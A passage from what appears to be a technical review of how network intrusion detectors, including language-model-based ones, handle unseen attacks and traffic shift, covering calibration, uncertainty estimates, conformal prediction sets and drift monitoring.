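| Reconnaissance | 0.999 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
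| Backdoor | 0.999 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Worms | 0.999 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Six attack families remained almost fully detectable. Only Fuzzers, which send malformed or random input to a program to make it fail, became much harder to detect, because they resemble benign traffic more than any other family does. Their difference from other attacks does not explain this, since the detector still caught Shellcode and Worms, which are at least as distinct.

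The average benign probability of 0.59 understates the detector's confidence on the Fuzzers flows it missed, because the average includes the 40% it caught. Those flows have a benign probability between 0 and 0.5, so the missed 60% must average between about 0.65 and 0.98. The published figures do not narrow this range, so the detector may have been much less confident in these errors than in its errors on NSL-KDD.

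Alalawi describes the link between resemblance to benign traffic and missed attacks as an association, not a proven mechanism. The link depends on the one family out of seven that failed, Fuzzers, and anything else unusual about that family would fit the results equally well. Fuzzers was also the hardest family to detect when it was in the training data. The test used two labels on UNSW-NB15, whereas the large calibration failure involved five labels on NSL-KDD. To establish a cause, a study would have to vary how closely an attack resembles benign traffic while keeping its other properties the same.

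Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) used the same design in an earlier study, *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, but explained the missed attacks differently. Their detectors caught most unseen attack classes, and the classes the detectors missed had feature distributions very different from those of the other attacks. The researchers measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values of one distribution must move to match another.

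The two explanations are compatible. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it barely distinguishes an attack just outside the range of known attacks from one far outside it, whereas the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the attack moves farther away. A two-label detector learns a boundary between benign traffic and the attacks in its training data. An unseen attack is likely to fall on the benign side if it is far from the known attacks and close to benign traffic.

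### Unseen attacks with a limit on false alarms

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), a single-author preprint, also withheld one attack family at a time but found many more failures. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign flows. The table shows the share of the withheld family's flows that each detector caught, averaged over five runs. All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks when every family was in the training data.

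| Withheld family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Botnet | 94% | 21% | 29% | 18% |
| Web attacks | 59% | 9% | 16% | 6% |
| Average | 76% | 40% | 26% | 23% |

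Every detector caught distributed denial-of-service attacks, probably because they resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that remained in the training data. However, the neural networks missed 96% of ordinary denial-of-service flows even after training on the distributed kind.

Detection rates also varied widely between runs by chance. The random forest caught 81–85% of unseen port scans in two runs and only 23–26% in the other three. The transformer caught 88% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The runs differed in their random samples of the data and, for the neural networks, in their starting values. The botnet and web-attack results are especially uncertain because each run had only 221 botnet and 32 web-attack test flows.

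On a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, average detection was 83% for the random forest, 71% for XGBoost and 29% for the convolutional network. XGBoost detected 100% of unseen password-guessing flows there, compared with 4% on CIC-IDS2017. Whether a detector recognises a new attack therefore depends both on the type of attack and on the other attacks and benign traffic in its training data.

Zaro did not measure calibration, but one experiment tested whether low confidence could reveal the missed attacks. The random forest and XGBoost used a separate label for each known attack type. They raised an alert if an attack label had the highest probability, or if "benign" had the highest probability but fell below a cut-off, again set to allow alerts on 1% of benign flows. Average detection of unseen families was 67% for the random forest, lower than with two labels, and 53% for XGBoost, higher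 than with two labels. Every missed attack had a benign probability above the cut-off, as did about 99% of benign flows. Raising the cut-off to catch more attacks would therefore also flag more benign traffic.

A classifier can have this problem despite a high AUROC. XGBoost's AUROC for unseen port scans was 0.949, but it caught only 10% of them. Suppose 10% of scans score above all benign flows, and each of the others scores above 94.5% of benign flows. The AUROC is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.945, or about 0.95. Catching the remaining scans would cause false alarms on about 5.5% of benign flows, or 55,000 per million.

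*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an even worse result on CIC-IDS2017. LightGBM and a random forest, both trained without the botnet and infiltration families, detected none of the 159 flows from those families. Weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign. LightGBM still tended to rank the attacks above benign traffic, with an AUROC of 0.755, but the random forest's AUROC was 0.431, worse than chance. Zaro's random forest detected 94% of botnet flows from the same original recording. The two studies used different thresholds and data processing, and both had few botnet flows to test.

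### Separating doubt from disagreement

A single network can still make a confident prediction about an unfamiliar flow, but the predictions of several networks in an ensemble may differ. A Bayesian neural network also produces several predictions, by learning a range of plausible values for each weight and using different draws from that range.

Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, use these differences to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

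H(p) = −(p_1 × log₂ p_1 + … + p_K × log₂ p_K)

It is 0 when one class has a probability of 1. With two classes, it is at most 1, when each has a probability of 0.5. The uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge is

model uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose two trees both give a flow a 50% chance of being an attack. The average prediction has an entropy of 1, and so does each tree's prediction, so model uncertainty is 0. The flow is ambiguous under both trees. If one tree instead gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50% and has an entropy of 1, but each tree's own entropy is 0, so model uncertainty is 1. Only the disagreement in the second case suggests that the training data did not determine which prediction is right.

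Talpini and colleagues tested several methods on the NetFlow version of TON_IoT, which has benign traffic and nine attack types. They withheld three, six or eight attack types from training and measured how well each method separated the unknown attacks from known traffic. Besides a plain network, a random forest and a Bayesian network, they tested four methods designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs:

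- The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, and rises when all the logits fall together.
- Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) estimates how common similar flows were in the training data, using the network's internal representation of each flow.
- The Energy-based Flow Classifier (EFC) fits a statistical model to each known class and flags flows that fit none of them.
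- The group's own method, UC-BNN, is a Bayesian network that adds uncertainty when a flow is farther from the centre of the training data than 99.5% of validation flows.

The table shows the average share of unknown flows that each method caught as the false-positive rate rose from 0 to 20%. Random guessing would score 0.10.

| Method | 3 unknown types | 6 unknown types | 8 unknown types | Mean AUROC |
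|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Energy score | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| DDU | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Bayesian network | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| EFC | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| UC-BNN | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The random forest and the two Bayesian networks were far better than the plain network in every experiment. EFC did well with three unknown attack types but poorly with eight, so a ranking based on a single set of unknown attacks can be misleading.

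The Bayesian approach also helped with known classes. Talpini and colleagues discarded more and more of the least confident predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy kept rising for the Bayesian networks and the random forest. It eventually fell for the plain networks, so some of those networks' most confident predictions were wrong.

These gains may be too small for an operations centre. At a false-positive rate of 20%, analysts on a network with a million known flows a day would receive 200,000 of them to review. A stricter limit can leave most attacks undetected. In Zaro's study, two anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic had average AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90 on attacks they had never seen, similar to those of the Bayesian methods here. When false alarms were limited to 1% of benign flows, they caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of those attacks. The two studies used different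 data, and Talpini and colleagues did not publish detection rates at that limit, so their methods could do better or worse.

Model disagreement cannot reveal an unknown attack when all the models make the same mistake. This can happen when they are trained on the same data, for example because every tree learned that short web connections are benign. Alalawi's random forest averaged 100 trees and had the lowest ECE of the three models on the NSL-KDD test file, but that ECE was still 0.170. Distance-based methods can miss an attack that closely resembles benign traffic. Such an attack is near the training data, so UC-BNN would add little or no uncertainty.

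### Unknown attacks from other networks

Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, point out that a new attack need not look unusual, whereas a picture of a new kind of object usually does. They tested six methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, using unknown attacks from the network that supplied the training data and from other networks. The methods found a substantial share of the attacks, and some combinations found almost all of them. Training the model to tell attack types apart helped, as did a training penalty that groups flows of the same type together. Combining methods can add false alarms. If two methods each flag 5% of benign flows, a rule that alerts when either one does can flag up to 10%.

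Detecting unknown traffic can look easier than it is when the unknown traffic in a test comes from another dataset. *NetMamba+* (2026) describes a pretrained traffic classifier that uses the entropy of its temperature-scaled probabilities to recognise unknown applications, attacks, VPN traffic and malware, with a best AUROC of 0.98. But all the known traffic came from one dataset, CipherSpectrum, so the classifier may have recognised differences in how the datasets were recorded rather than anything specific to attacks. If so, benign traffic from the networks in the other datasets could also look unknown. The result also depended on choosing a suitable temperature.

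Ensembles have modestly reduced confident errors in malware detection. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, tested classifiers on a dataset of mostly packed malware, which hides its code through compression or encryption. They used a conformal method to decide which predictions to accept. Replacing ordinary probabilities with uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of neural networks lowered the rate of wrongly accepted predictions from 22.8% to 16%. The ensemble also did better than PriorNet, a single network that learns to express uncertainty from examples of unfamiliar data. Yumlembam and colleagues suspect that PriorNet's dependence on such examples put it at a disadvantage. Intrusion detectors that depend on them would have the same problem, because nobody has examples of future attacks.

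## When prediction sets lose coverage although accuracy holds

The detectors in the previous section were often confident in wrong labels. Prediction sets can also fail when a detector's top label is right but has too low a probability to enter the set. Li reports an extreme case in which the sets never contained the true label, even though two of the detectors were right about 78% of the time. Li's study is a single-author preprint that used laboratory traffic.

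### Six language models on unfamiliar traffic

Li's system has two stages. The first sorts each flow into one of five categories (normal, denial of service, scanning, credential access or exploitation), and the second identifies the variant of the attack. Both stages use a language model. Software writes the flow's features as text, and the model computes the probability that each category name comes next. Dividing each probability by the sum of all five gives class probabilities that add up to 1.

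A detector that takes text input can run on a dataset with different features. Li (2026) points out in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that an engineer would have to retrain a model with fixed input columns.

Li tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each dataset, Li fine-tuned every model by training a small set of additional weights, then set a conformal threshold on other flows from the same dataset. Li then ran each model, with its weights and threshold unchanged, on 2,000 flows from the other dataset. Li used only the first stage in this test because the two datasets have no attack variants in common. The whole system had an error budget of 10%, with 5% allotted to the first stage by default. On the dataset used for training, this stage's prediction sets omitted the true label for 3–5% of flows.

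On the other dataset, it missed the true label for all 2,000 flows in each of the 12 tests. The table shows the minimum probability a label needed to enter a set, the accuracy of the top label and the share of empty sets. CIC stands for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and RT for RT-IoT2022.

| Model | Needed, CIC → RT | Accuracy | Empty sets | Needed, RT → CIC | Accuracy | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
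| Gemma-2 9B | above 0.9999 | 77.9% | 100% | above 0.9999 | 0.6% | 95.7% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.986 | 77.3% | 100% | 0.985 | 24.8% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.998 | 4.0% | 100% | 0.999 | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.979 | 10.0% | 99.7% | 0.984 | 26.1% | 100% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.946 | 13.7% | 100% | 0.998 | 25.2% | 100% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.992 | 10.4% | 100% | 0.988 | 10.5% | 100% |

### Why no true label entered a set

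When Li moved Qwen-3 32B from RT-IoT2022 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a label needed a probability of at least 0.988 to enter a prediction set. The highest probability the model gave any true label was 0.866, so no set contained the true label, even for the 210 or so of 2,000 flows where the model's top label was correct. Practically all the sets were empty, so its wrong labels almost always fell below 0.988 too.

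The threshold was this strict because the model gave very high probabilities to the correct labels in its source dataset. In Li's tests on familiar traffic, the calibration set for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 had 500 flows. With an allowed error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 476th smallest conformal score. If the cross-dataset test also used 500 calibration flows, Gemma-2 gave the true label a probability above 0.9999 for at least 476 of them. A correct label with a probability of 0.999 would then be left out of the prediction set. The more closely a model fits its source data, the smaller the drop in confidence needed to leave its prediction sets empty.

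A smaller error budget would have raised the threshold on the conformal score. In the Qwen-3 32B test, the threshold would have had to rise from 0.012 to 0.134 to admit even the most probable true label. Li reports cross-dataset results for only one error budget, so they do not show how quickly coverage would recover as the budget shrinks.

Li concludes that distribution shift destroys calibrated confidence rather than accuracy, but the test measured coverage, not calibration. LLaMA-3 was 77.3% accurate on RT-IoT2022, and nearly all its top probabilities were below 0.986, so nearly all its prediction sets were empty. That could have happened with an average confidence of 0.77, which would match its accuracy, or 0.97, which would be far too high. Calculating the expected calibration error (ECE) from the same probabilities would show how well calibrated the model was.

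### Did accuracy really hold?

Accuracy exceeded 30% in only two of the 12 tests. It averaged 26%, and half the tests scored below the 20% expected from random guessing among five labels. The claim that accuracy can hold while coverage disappears therefore depends on those two tests, in which Gemma-2 and LLaMA-3 were moved from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to RT-IoT2022.

Even these two models may not have recognised much. If about 77% of the 2,000 RT-IoT2022 flows were denial of service, a program that gave every flow that label would be just as accurate. Li does not report the class mix, so the actual share is unknown. The flows cannot all have been scans, because the test portion of RT-IoT2022 contained only 1,526 scans. Denial of service could make up a large share, since attacks account for about 90% of the dataset once its Amazon Alexa flows are excluded.

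The accuracies are also suspicious. Gemma-2 and LLaMA-3 come from different developers, yet their results differ by less than one percentage point. The three Qwen-3 models scored between 10% and 14%, close to the 10% share of normal traffic without the Alexa flows. This pattern would appear if Gemma-2 and LLaMA-3 labelled almost everything denial of service and the Qwen-3 models labelled almost everything normal. Confirming this would require a count of the predicted labels. If Gemma-2 gave every flow the same label, its macro-F1 would be only about 0.2, and the test would show a loss of both accuracy and coverage.

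The way a language model scores labels could contribute to such a pattern. In the study of manipulated traffic, Li notes that the score depends on the length of a category's name, because longer names have more tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a model is so unsure about a flow that it gives every token a probability of 0.5. A one-token name scores 0.5 and a two-token name scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If these are the only two labels, their class probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33, although nothing in the flow favours either one. Li kept the names fixed between calibration and testing, which preserves coverage on familiar data but does not remove the preference for shorter names.

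### What changes if every set includes the top label

The figure of 100% also depends on how the sets treat uncertainty. Suppose Li had added the top label to every set. The original sets never contained the true label, so the enlarged sets would contain it exactly when the top label was correct. Coverage would equal accuracy:

| Test | Miscoverage in Li's test | Miscoverage with the top label always included |
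|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, CIC → RT | 100% | 22.1% |
| LLaMA-3, CIC → RT | 100% | 22.7% |
| Mistral, RT → CIC | 100% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-3 32B, RT → CIC | 100% | 89.5% |
| Gemma-2, RT → CIC | 100% | 99.4% |

Adding labels cannot reduce coverage, so this change would preserve the guarantee on familiar data. Miscoverage would still be far above 5% in all 12 tests, so the conformal guarantee fails under either rule. However, the uniform 100% miscoverage comes from the choice of score and from counting empty sets as failures.

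The top label was more reliable than the prediction set even without distribution shift. Li compared passing flows to the second stage with every label in the set and with only the top label. Both stages covered the true labels for 92.7% of flows with the sets and 94.3% with the top label, and the top label did better for all six models on both datasets. More than 99.9% of the sets held either one label or none, so they almost never gave an analyst alternatives to consider, and they left out some correct labels.

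Withholding a label can still be useful. If an operator sends flows with empty sets to analysts, the detector makes few mistakes on the new network, but it also labels almost no flows automatically. If it always included the top label, it would make 2,000 automatic decisions per test, and between 22% and 99% of them would be wrong.

Gemma-2's transfer to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was different because 4.3% of its prediction sets were not empty. Each of these roughly 86 sets contained a single wrong label, to which the model had assigned a probability above 0.9999. An operator who trusted single-label sets would have acted on all of these errors.

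### Why a system that never acts meets a limit on errors

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, uses a measure that treats empty sets as harmless. The system assigns attack alerts to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It acts only if the prediction set contains exactly one label and otherwise sends the alert to an analyst. Li then limits the share of all alerts that the system labels automatically and wrongly. This share is a product:

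wrong automatic labels = action rate × error rate among the alerts it acts on

If the action rate is zero, the product is zero, so a system that never acts meets any limit. A system that seldom acts can meet the limit even if it is always wrong. For example, a 5% limit on 1,000 alerts allows up to 50 wrong automatic labels, so a detector that acts on 40 alerts and gets all 40 wrong is within the limit.

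Gemma-2 did almost exactly this in the earlier cross-dataset test. It acted on 4.3% of the flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and was wrong each time. In the other 11 tests, the system would have acted on at most 0.3% of flows. All 12 tests would therefore meet a limit that allows wrong automatic labels on 5% of all flows, even though all 12 had 100% miscoverage.

The two measures fit together because the system acts only on sets with one label:

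miscoverage = wrong automatic labels + deferred alerts whose set misses the true label

For Gemma-2, the total miscoverage of 100% is the sum of 4.3% and 95.7%. Conformal calibration limits total miscoverage on familiar data, so it also limits wrong automatic labels there. But some or all of the permitted miscoverage may be alerts that the system has already deferred.

For this reason, raising the permitted error can reduce automation. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Li increased the error budget for Qwen-3 8B from 5% to 20%. The stricter threshold on probabilities left more prediction sets empty, which reduced correct automation from 96% to 78% and gave analysts more work. Wrong automatic labels fell from 3% to zero.

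### Eight transfers that stay below the limit

Li tested whether a threshold from one dataset works on another, using two models and a limit of 5%. The test covered only attack flows.

| Model | Source → target | Wrong automatic labels | Correct automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → HIKARI-2021 | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen-3 8B | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → RT-IoT2022 | 1.1% | 96.2% |
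| Qwen-3 8B | HIKARI-2021 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-3 8B | RT-IoT2022 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → HIKARI-2021 | 0.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → RT-IoT2022 | 0.3% | 99.2% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | HIKARI-2021 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | RT-IoT2022 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.0% | 58.0% |

The rate of wrong automatic labels stayed below the limit in all eight transfers, although nothing guaranteed this across datasets. The share of attacks handled automatically varied much more. In the worst transfer, the system handled 4.3% of attacks and sent the rest to analysts. Li attributes this to a threshold that was too cautious because it was calibrated on only two tested attack techniques from HIKARI-2021, then applied to three from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The perfect results on HIKARI-2021 are less certain than they look because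 Li had only 226 attack flows from that dataset.

These results also weaken the case for a general collapse of coverage. When LLaMA-3 moved from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to RT-IoT2022, it gave correct single labels to 99.2% of attacks, so its coverage was at least 99.2%. In the earlier test, the same model had zero coverage for the same pair of datasets.

Differences between the two tests could explain this. The later one excludes benign flows, drops the probability of "normal" and rescales the attack probabilities to sum to 1. If a model rates a flow 0.60 normal, 0.38 denial of service and 0.02 exploitation, dividing by the 0.40 total for attacks raises denial of service to 0.95. Many more labels can then pass a strict threshold. Li also describes the models in the later test as not fine-tuned, so that test transferred only the threshold between datasets, while the earlier one also transferred a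 fine-tuned model.

The description of these models as untuned is hard to reconcile with Li's other work. In the smoothing study, Li concludes that the language models need fine-tuning on each dataset, yet the models here correctly labelled an average of 83% of attacks on familiar data. If they were fine-tuned, the transfer results would depend on which dataset was used for training. An independent test that varied the model, score and threshold one at a time would show which of them causes the loss of coverage.

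### Requiring the system to act

Li proposes adding a minimum action rate to the limit on wrong labels. If the system acts on at least a share ρ of alerts and labels at most a share α automatically and wrongly, then

correct automatic labels ≥ ρ − α

error rate among the alerts it acts on ≤ α / ρ

With ρ = 0.80 and α = 0.05, at least 75% of alerts get a correct automatic label, and at most 6.25% of the automatic labels are wrong. A system that labels no alerts automatically cannot meet the 75% minimum.

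The difference matters even on familiar data. On RT-IoT2022, Gemma-2 wrongly labelled 3.6% of all attacks, which is below the 5% limit. But it acted on only 9.9% of attacks, and 36.3% of those labels were wrong. An operator who checked only the limit would approve the system despite both problems.

Operators can measure the action rate without true labels by counting the sets with one label. To get a lower bound on the rate, Li subtracts a margin for sampling error, √(ln(1/δ) / 2m). Here m is the number of alerts and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is too high. With δ = 0.1, the margin is 3 percentage points for 1,288 alerts but 21 points for 26, the number left for testing on HIKARI-2021 after calibration. After this subtraction, 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset still had an action rate of at least 50% on familiar data.

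A low action rate can result from a poorly chosen threshold, a strict error limit or a weak model. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Li used only the calibration flows to find a better threshold for Gemma-2, which raised its action rate on test flows from 55.2% to 60.5% while keeping wrong labels below 5%. For Mistral on the same dataset, no threshold could raise the action rate above the existing 38.0% without breaking the 5% limit. Raising it would take a looser limit or a better model, and finding this out required labelled data.

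Li began this work after a LightGBM detector deferred every alert from RT-IoT2022 and so met its limit perfectly. Li then retrained the detector 20 times with different random seeds. None of the new versions deferred every alert, and each correctly labelled about 95% of attacks. The original failure was probably an accident of one training run, but the argument about inactive systems does not depend on it.

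### Coverage can fail without empty sets

A minimum action rate protects against a system that defers everything, but after a change of setting, a system may act often and be wrong most of the time. A medical study shows this. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to recognise chronic kidney disease (CKD) using 400 patient records from a hospital in India. Eniolade used 60 of these patients to set conformal thresholds for 90% coverage, then applied the models to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

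| Model | Coverage, Indian test patients | Boston: correct single label | Boston: wrong single label | Boston: empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23 | 74 | 0 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20 | 58 | 19 |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22 | 24 | 51 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21 | 70 | 6 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24 | 72 | 1 |

The random forest's coverage fell from 96.7% to 20.6%. Yet 78 of its 97 prediction sets held exactly one label, and 58 of those labels were wrong. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient a single label. It was right for 23 of them, the same number who had the disease, so it may have labelled everyone ill. Only XGBoost showed a strong sign of trouble, returning empty sets for more than half the patients.

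Accuracy did not hold in this study. The area under the ROC curve fell from 1.00 for every model to between 0.48 and 0.58, so the models were little better than chance at ranking sick patients above healthy ones. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 features, and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from the Indian data. The data are also a small sample intended for testing software. Eniolade therefore presents the results as a stress test, not as an estimate of how the models would perform in a clinic.

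Eniolade considers the lower share of sick patients, 24% compared with 62.5%, the most direct cause of the calibration error. This difference cannot explain the loss of coverage, because if patients within each class had looked the same in both hospitals, the random forest's coverage could have fallen only to about 93%, even if all its misses had been healthy patients. The change in ranking must also have another cause, such as the missing features or the different way of diagnosing the disease.

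Logistic regression could not have produced an empty set for any patient. On the Indian test data, some of its sets contained both labels, so the probability threshold for including a label was at most 0.5. The more probable of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5, so it always enters the set. An operator therefore could not rely on empty sets from this model as a warning. The support vector machine's share of single-label sets even rose slightly in Boston, from 91.8% to 93.8%.

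A hospital that used these models could have detected a fall in coverage only once it had the true diagnoses. Until then, it would have seen mostly confident single answers, so the fall would not have warned operators immediately, contrary to Eniolade's suggestion.

Intrusion detectors can fail in the same way. Whether the failure is visible depends on whether a detector's confidence in unfamiliar flows exceeds its threshold. Alalawi did not build prediction sets for the NSL-KDD test file, but XGBoost's average confidence there was about 0.98. If a label had needed a probability of at least 0.95 to enter a set, at least 60% of the sets would have contained a label. For many of the attacks that XGBoost missed, that label would probably have been "normal".

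## What can be monitored with and without labels

An operator who installs a detector on a new network needs to know whether the traffic has changed, whether the detector performs worse, and which repair would help. The operator can detect many traffic changes without labels. Measuring the drop in performance requires true labels, or an assumption about the shift that the operator cannot fully check without labels. Choosing a repair usually requires labels too.

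### Comparing the traffic itself

The simplest check compares one feature at a time. The operator divides the feature's range into bins and finds the share of source flows (p) and target flows (q) in each bin. The population stability index (PSI) is

PSI = sum over bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic uses cumulative shares instead. It is the largest gap, at any value x, between the share of source flows and the share of target flows at or below x. The table shows both measures for an invented packet-length feature.

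| | Source | Target, small change | Target, large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short packets | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| Medium packets | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Long packets | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| PSI | | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| KS | | 0.05 | 0.30 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means negligible drift, and 0.25 or more means severe drift. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* points out that these limits are rules of thumb, not statistical tests. PSI also has no maximum. The preprint uses ten bins with equal numbers of source flows and adds one millionth to any empty target bin before taking the logarithm. A single empty bin therefore contributes about 0.1 × ln(100,000) = 1.15, more than four times the threshold for severe drift. For this reason, the preprint uses PSI to count and rank the drifting features, and uses KS, which cannot exceed 1, to describe the size of the change.

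Sample size affects both measures. With ten bins, two samples of 100 flows each from the same network have an average PSI of about 0.18, which would count as moderate drift. With a million flows in each sample, a KS statistic of only 0.002 is statistically significant at the 5% level, although a difference that small rarely matters.

Between CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019, 36 of the 45 shared features passed the threshold for severe drift, two drifted moderately and seven were stable. The KS statistic was at least 0.20 for 33 features and between 0.76 and 0.79 for those that changed most. The features that changed most describe forward packet lengths, the time between packets and packet rates, which a flood of attack traffic would change.

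A change in the class mix could explain part of this drift. Among benign and distributed denial-of-service flows, the benign share fell from about 38% to 3%. If each class had looked the same in both datasets, this 35-point drop could have produced a KS statistic of at most 0.35. Assuming the comparison covered only these two classes, the values near 0.8 show that the flows within at least one class also changed.

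Checking features separately can miss a change in how they combine. For example, if long connections used to carry many bytes and short ones few, and the new network reverses this, the distributions of duration and byte count can each stay the same. A domain classifier, like the one Alalawi trained to tell familiar flows from those in the official test file, can detect such a change.

Data from two domains can be easy to tell apart even when the shift between them does a model little harm. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested vision models for search-and-rescue robots on simulated images and on photographs of the same arena. A domain classifier using six colour statistics per image distinguished simulation from reality with an AUROC of 0.999, but the accuracy of the robots' terrain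 classifier fell only from 60.4% to 58.1%. Alalawi's separability scores for two intrusion benchmarks were also poor predictors of how much calibration worsened.

### Watching the detector's output

An operator can average a detector's confidence without labels, and confidence is closer to the detector's decisions than raw features are. But under shift, average confidence can stay far above accuracy, as it did for Alalawi's XGBoost detector on the NSL-KDD test file. A sudden fall in confidence is a reason to investigate, but a detector may also fail while its confidence stays steady.

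The share of prediction sets that are empty has a known normal range. An empty set never contains the true label, so on exchangeable data the average empty-set rate cannot exceed the error budget. With a budget of 5%, chance variation among 1,000 new flows is about 0.7 percentage points, so an empty-set rate of 10% would be a clear warning if the calibration set was large. In Li's 12 cross-dataset tests, at least 96% of the sets were empty.

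Li recommends tracking the share of single-label sets and the mean set size, and periodically using labels to measure miscoverage. On familiar traffic with a total budget of 10%, the first stage of Li's system returned an average of 0.96 labels per flow. A fall to 0.5 would be easy to notice, but the average could stay at 0.96 if the detector began returning confident wrong labels.

### Conformal evaluation

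Conformal evaluation applies a similar comparison to individual predictions, measuring how unusual each input is compared with earlier examples of the label the detector assigned. Jordaney and colleagues introduced the approach to security in 2017 with Transcend, a system that rejects suspicious malware classifications. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero and colleagues, 2022) presented versions that need less computation. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to a stream of network flows and used it to trigger retraining. *FADES* (Barrett, Dorai and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extended those experiments.

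The procedure for a two-label detector is:

1. Compute the conformal score of each labelled calibration flow, as for prediction sets, and keep separate lists for attacks and benign flows.
2. For a new flow, compute the score of the predicted label.
3. Calculate a p-value: (1 + the number of calibration scores for that label that are at least as high) / (1 + the number of calibration scores for that label).
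4. Group the new flows into chunks and find the share of each chunk with a p-value at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05.
5. If this share exceeds a threshold close to that level, retrain the detector on recent labelled flows and recalculate the scores.

Suppose the detector predicts "attack" with probability 0.7, so the flow's score is 0.3. If 4 of 99 attack scores in the calibration data are at least 0.3, the p-value is 5/100 = 0.05.

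Detecting drift this way needs no labels for the new traffic, but retraining does. The method cannot find a missed attack if the detector gives it a typical benign probability, because the flow's p-value will be ordinary. With two labels, it can also miss drift among flows predicted to be attacks. The predicted label has a probability of at least 0.5, so its score cannot exceed 0.5. If the detector misclassified more than 5% of the attacks in the calibration data, more than 5% of the attack scores are at least 0.5, and no later "attack" prediction can have a p-value of 0.05 or lower.

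The versions differ in how they obtain calibration scores. The inductive version sets aside one part of the labelled data. The cross-conformal version divides the data into several parts, then scores each part with a model trained on the others. To save time, Barrett and colleagues propose an approximation that trains one model on all the data and uses it to score every part.

The published algorithm pools the scores from all parts, so dividing the data does not change the result, although *FADES* credits the division for the method's good results. This shortcut amounts to scoring a model on its own training flows, which it usually fits better than new ones. New flows can therefore look unusual even without a shift.

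### What FIRCE and FADES detected

Barrett and colleagues recorded traffic from ten household devices and attacked them with several kinds of flood. A second recording added HULK, a web flood that was absent from the first. They trained each detector on one of three datasets (the first recording, UNSW-NB15 or CSE-CIC-IDS2018) and ran it on the second recording.

The table shows F1, with the number of updates in brackets. The last column gives the average and standard deviation over 25 runs in *FADES*.

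| Training data | Inductive | Cross-conformal | Approximate, one run | Approximate, 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory | 1.000 (0) | 1.000 (2) | 1.000 (2) | 0.982 ± 0.003 (1.4) |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.993 (0) | 0.986 (7) | 0.989 (4) | 0.958 ± 0.019 (3.4) |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.929 (2) | 0.981 (2) | 0.982 (2) | 0.778 ± 0.249 (1.0) |

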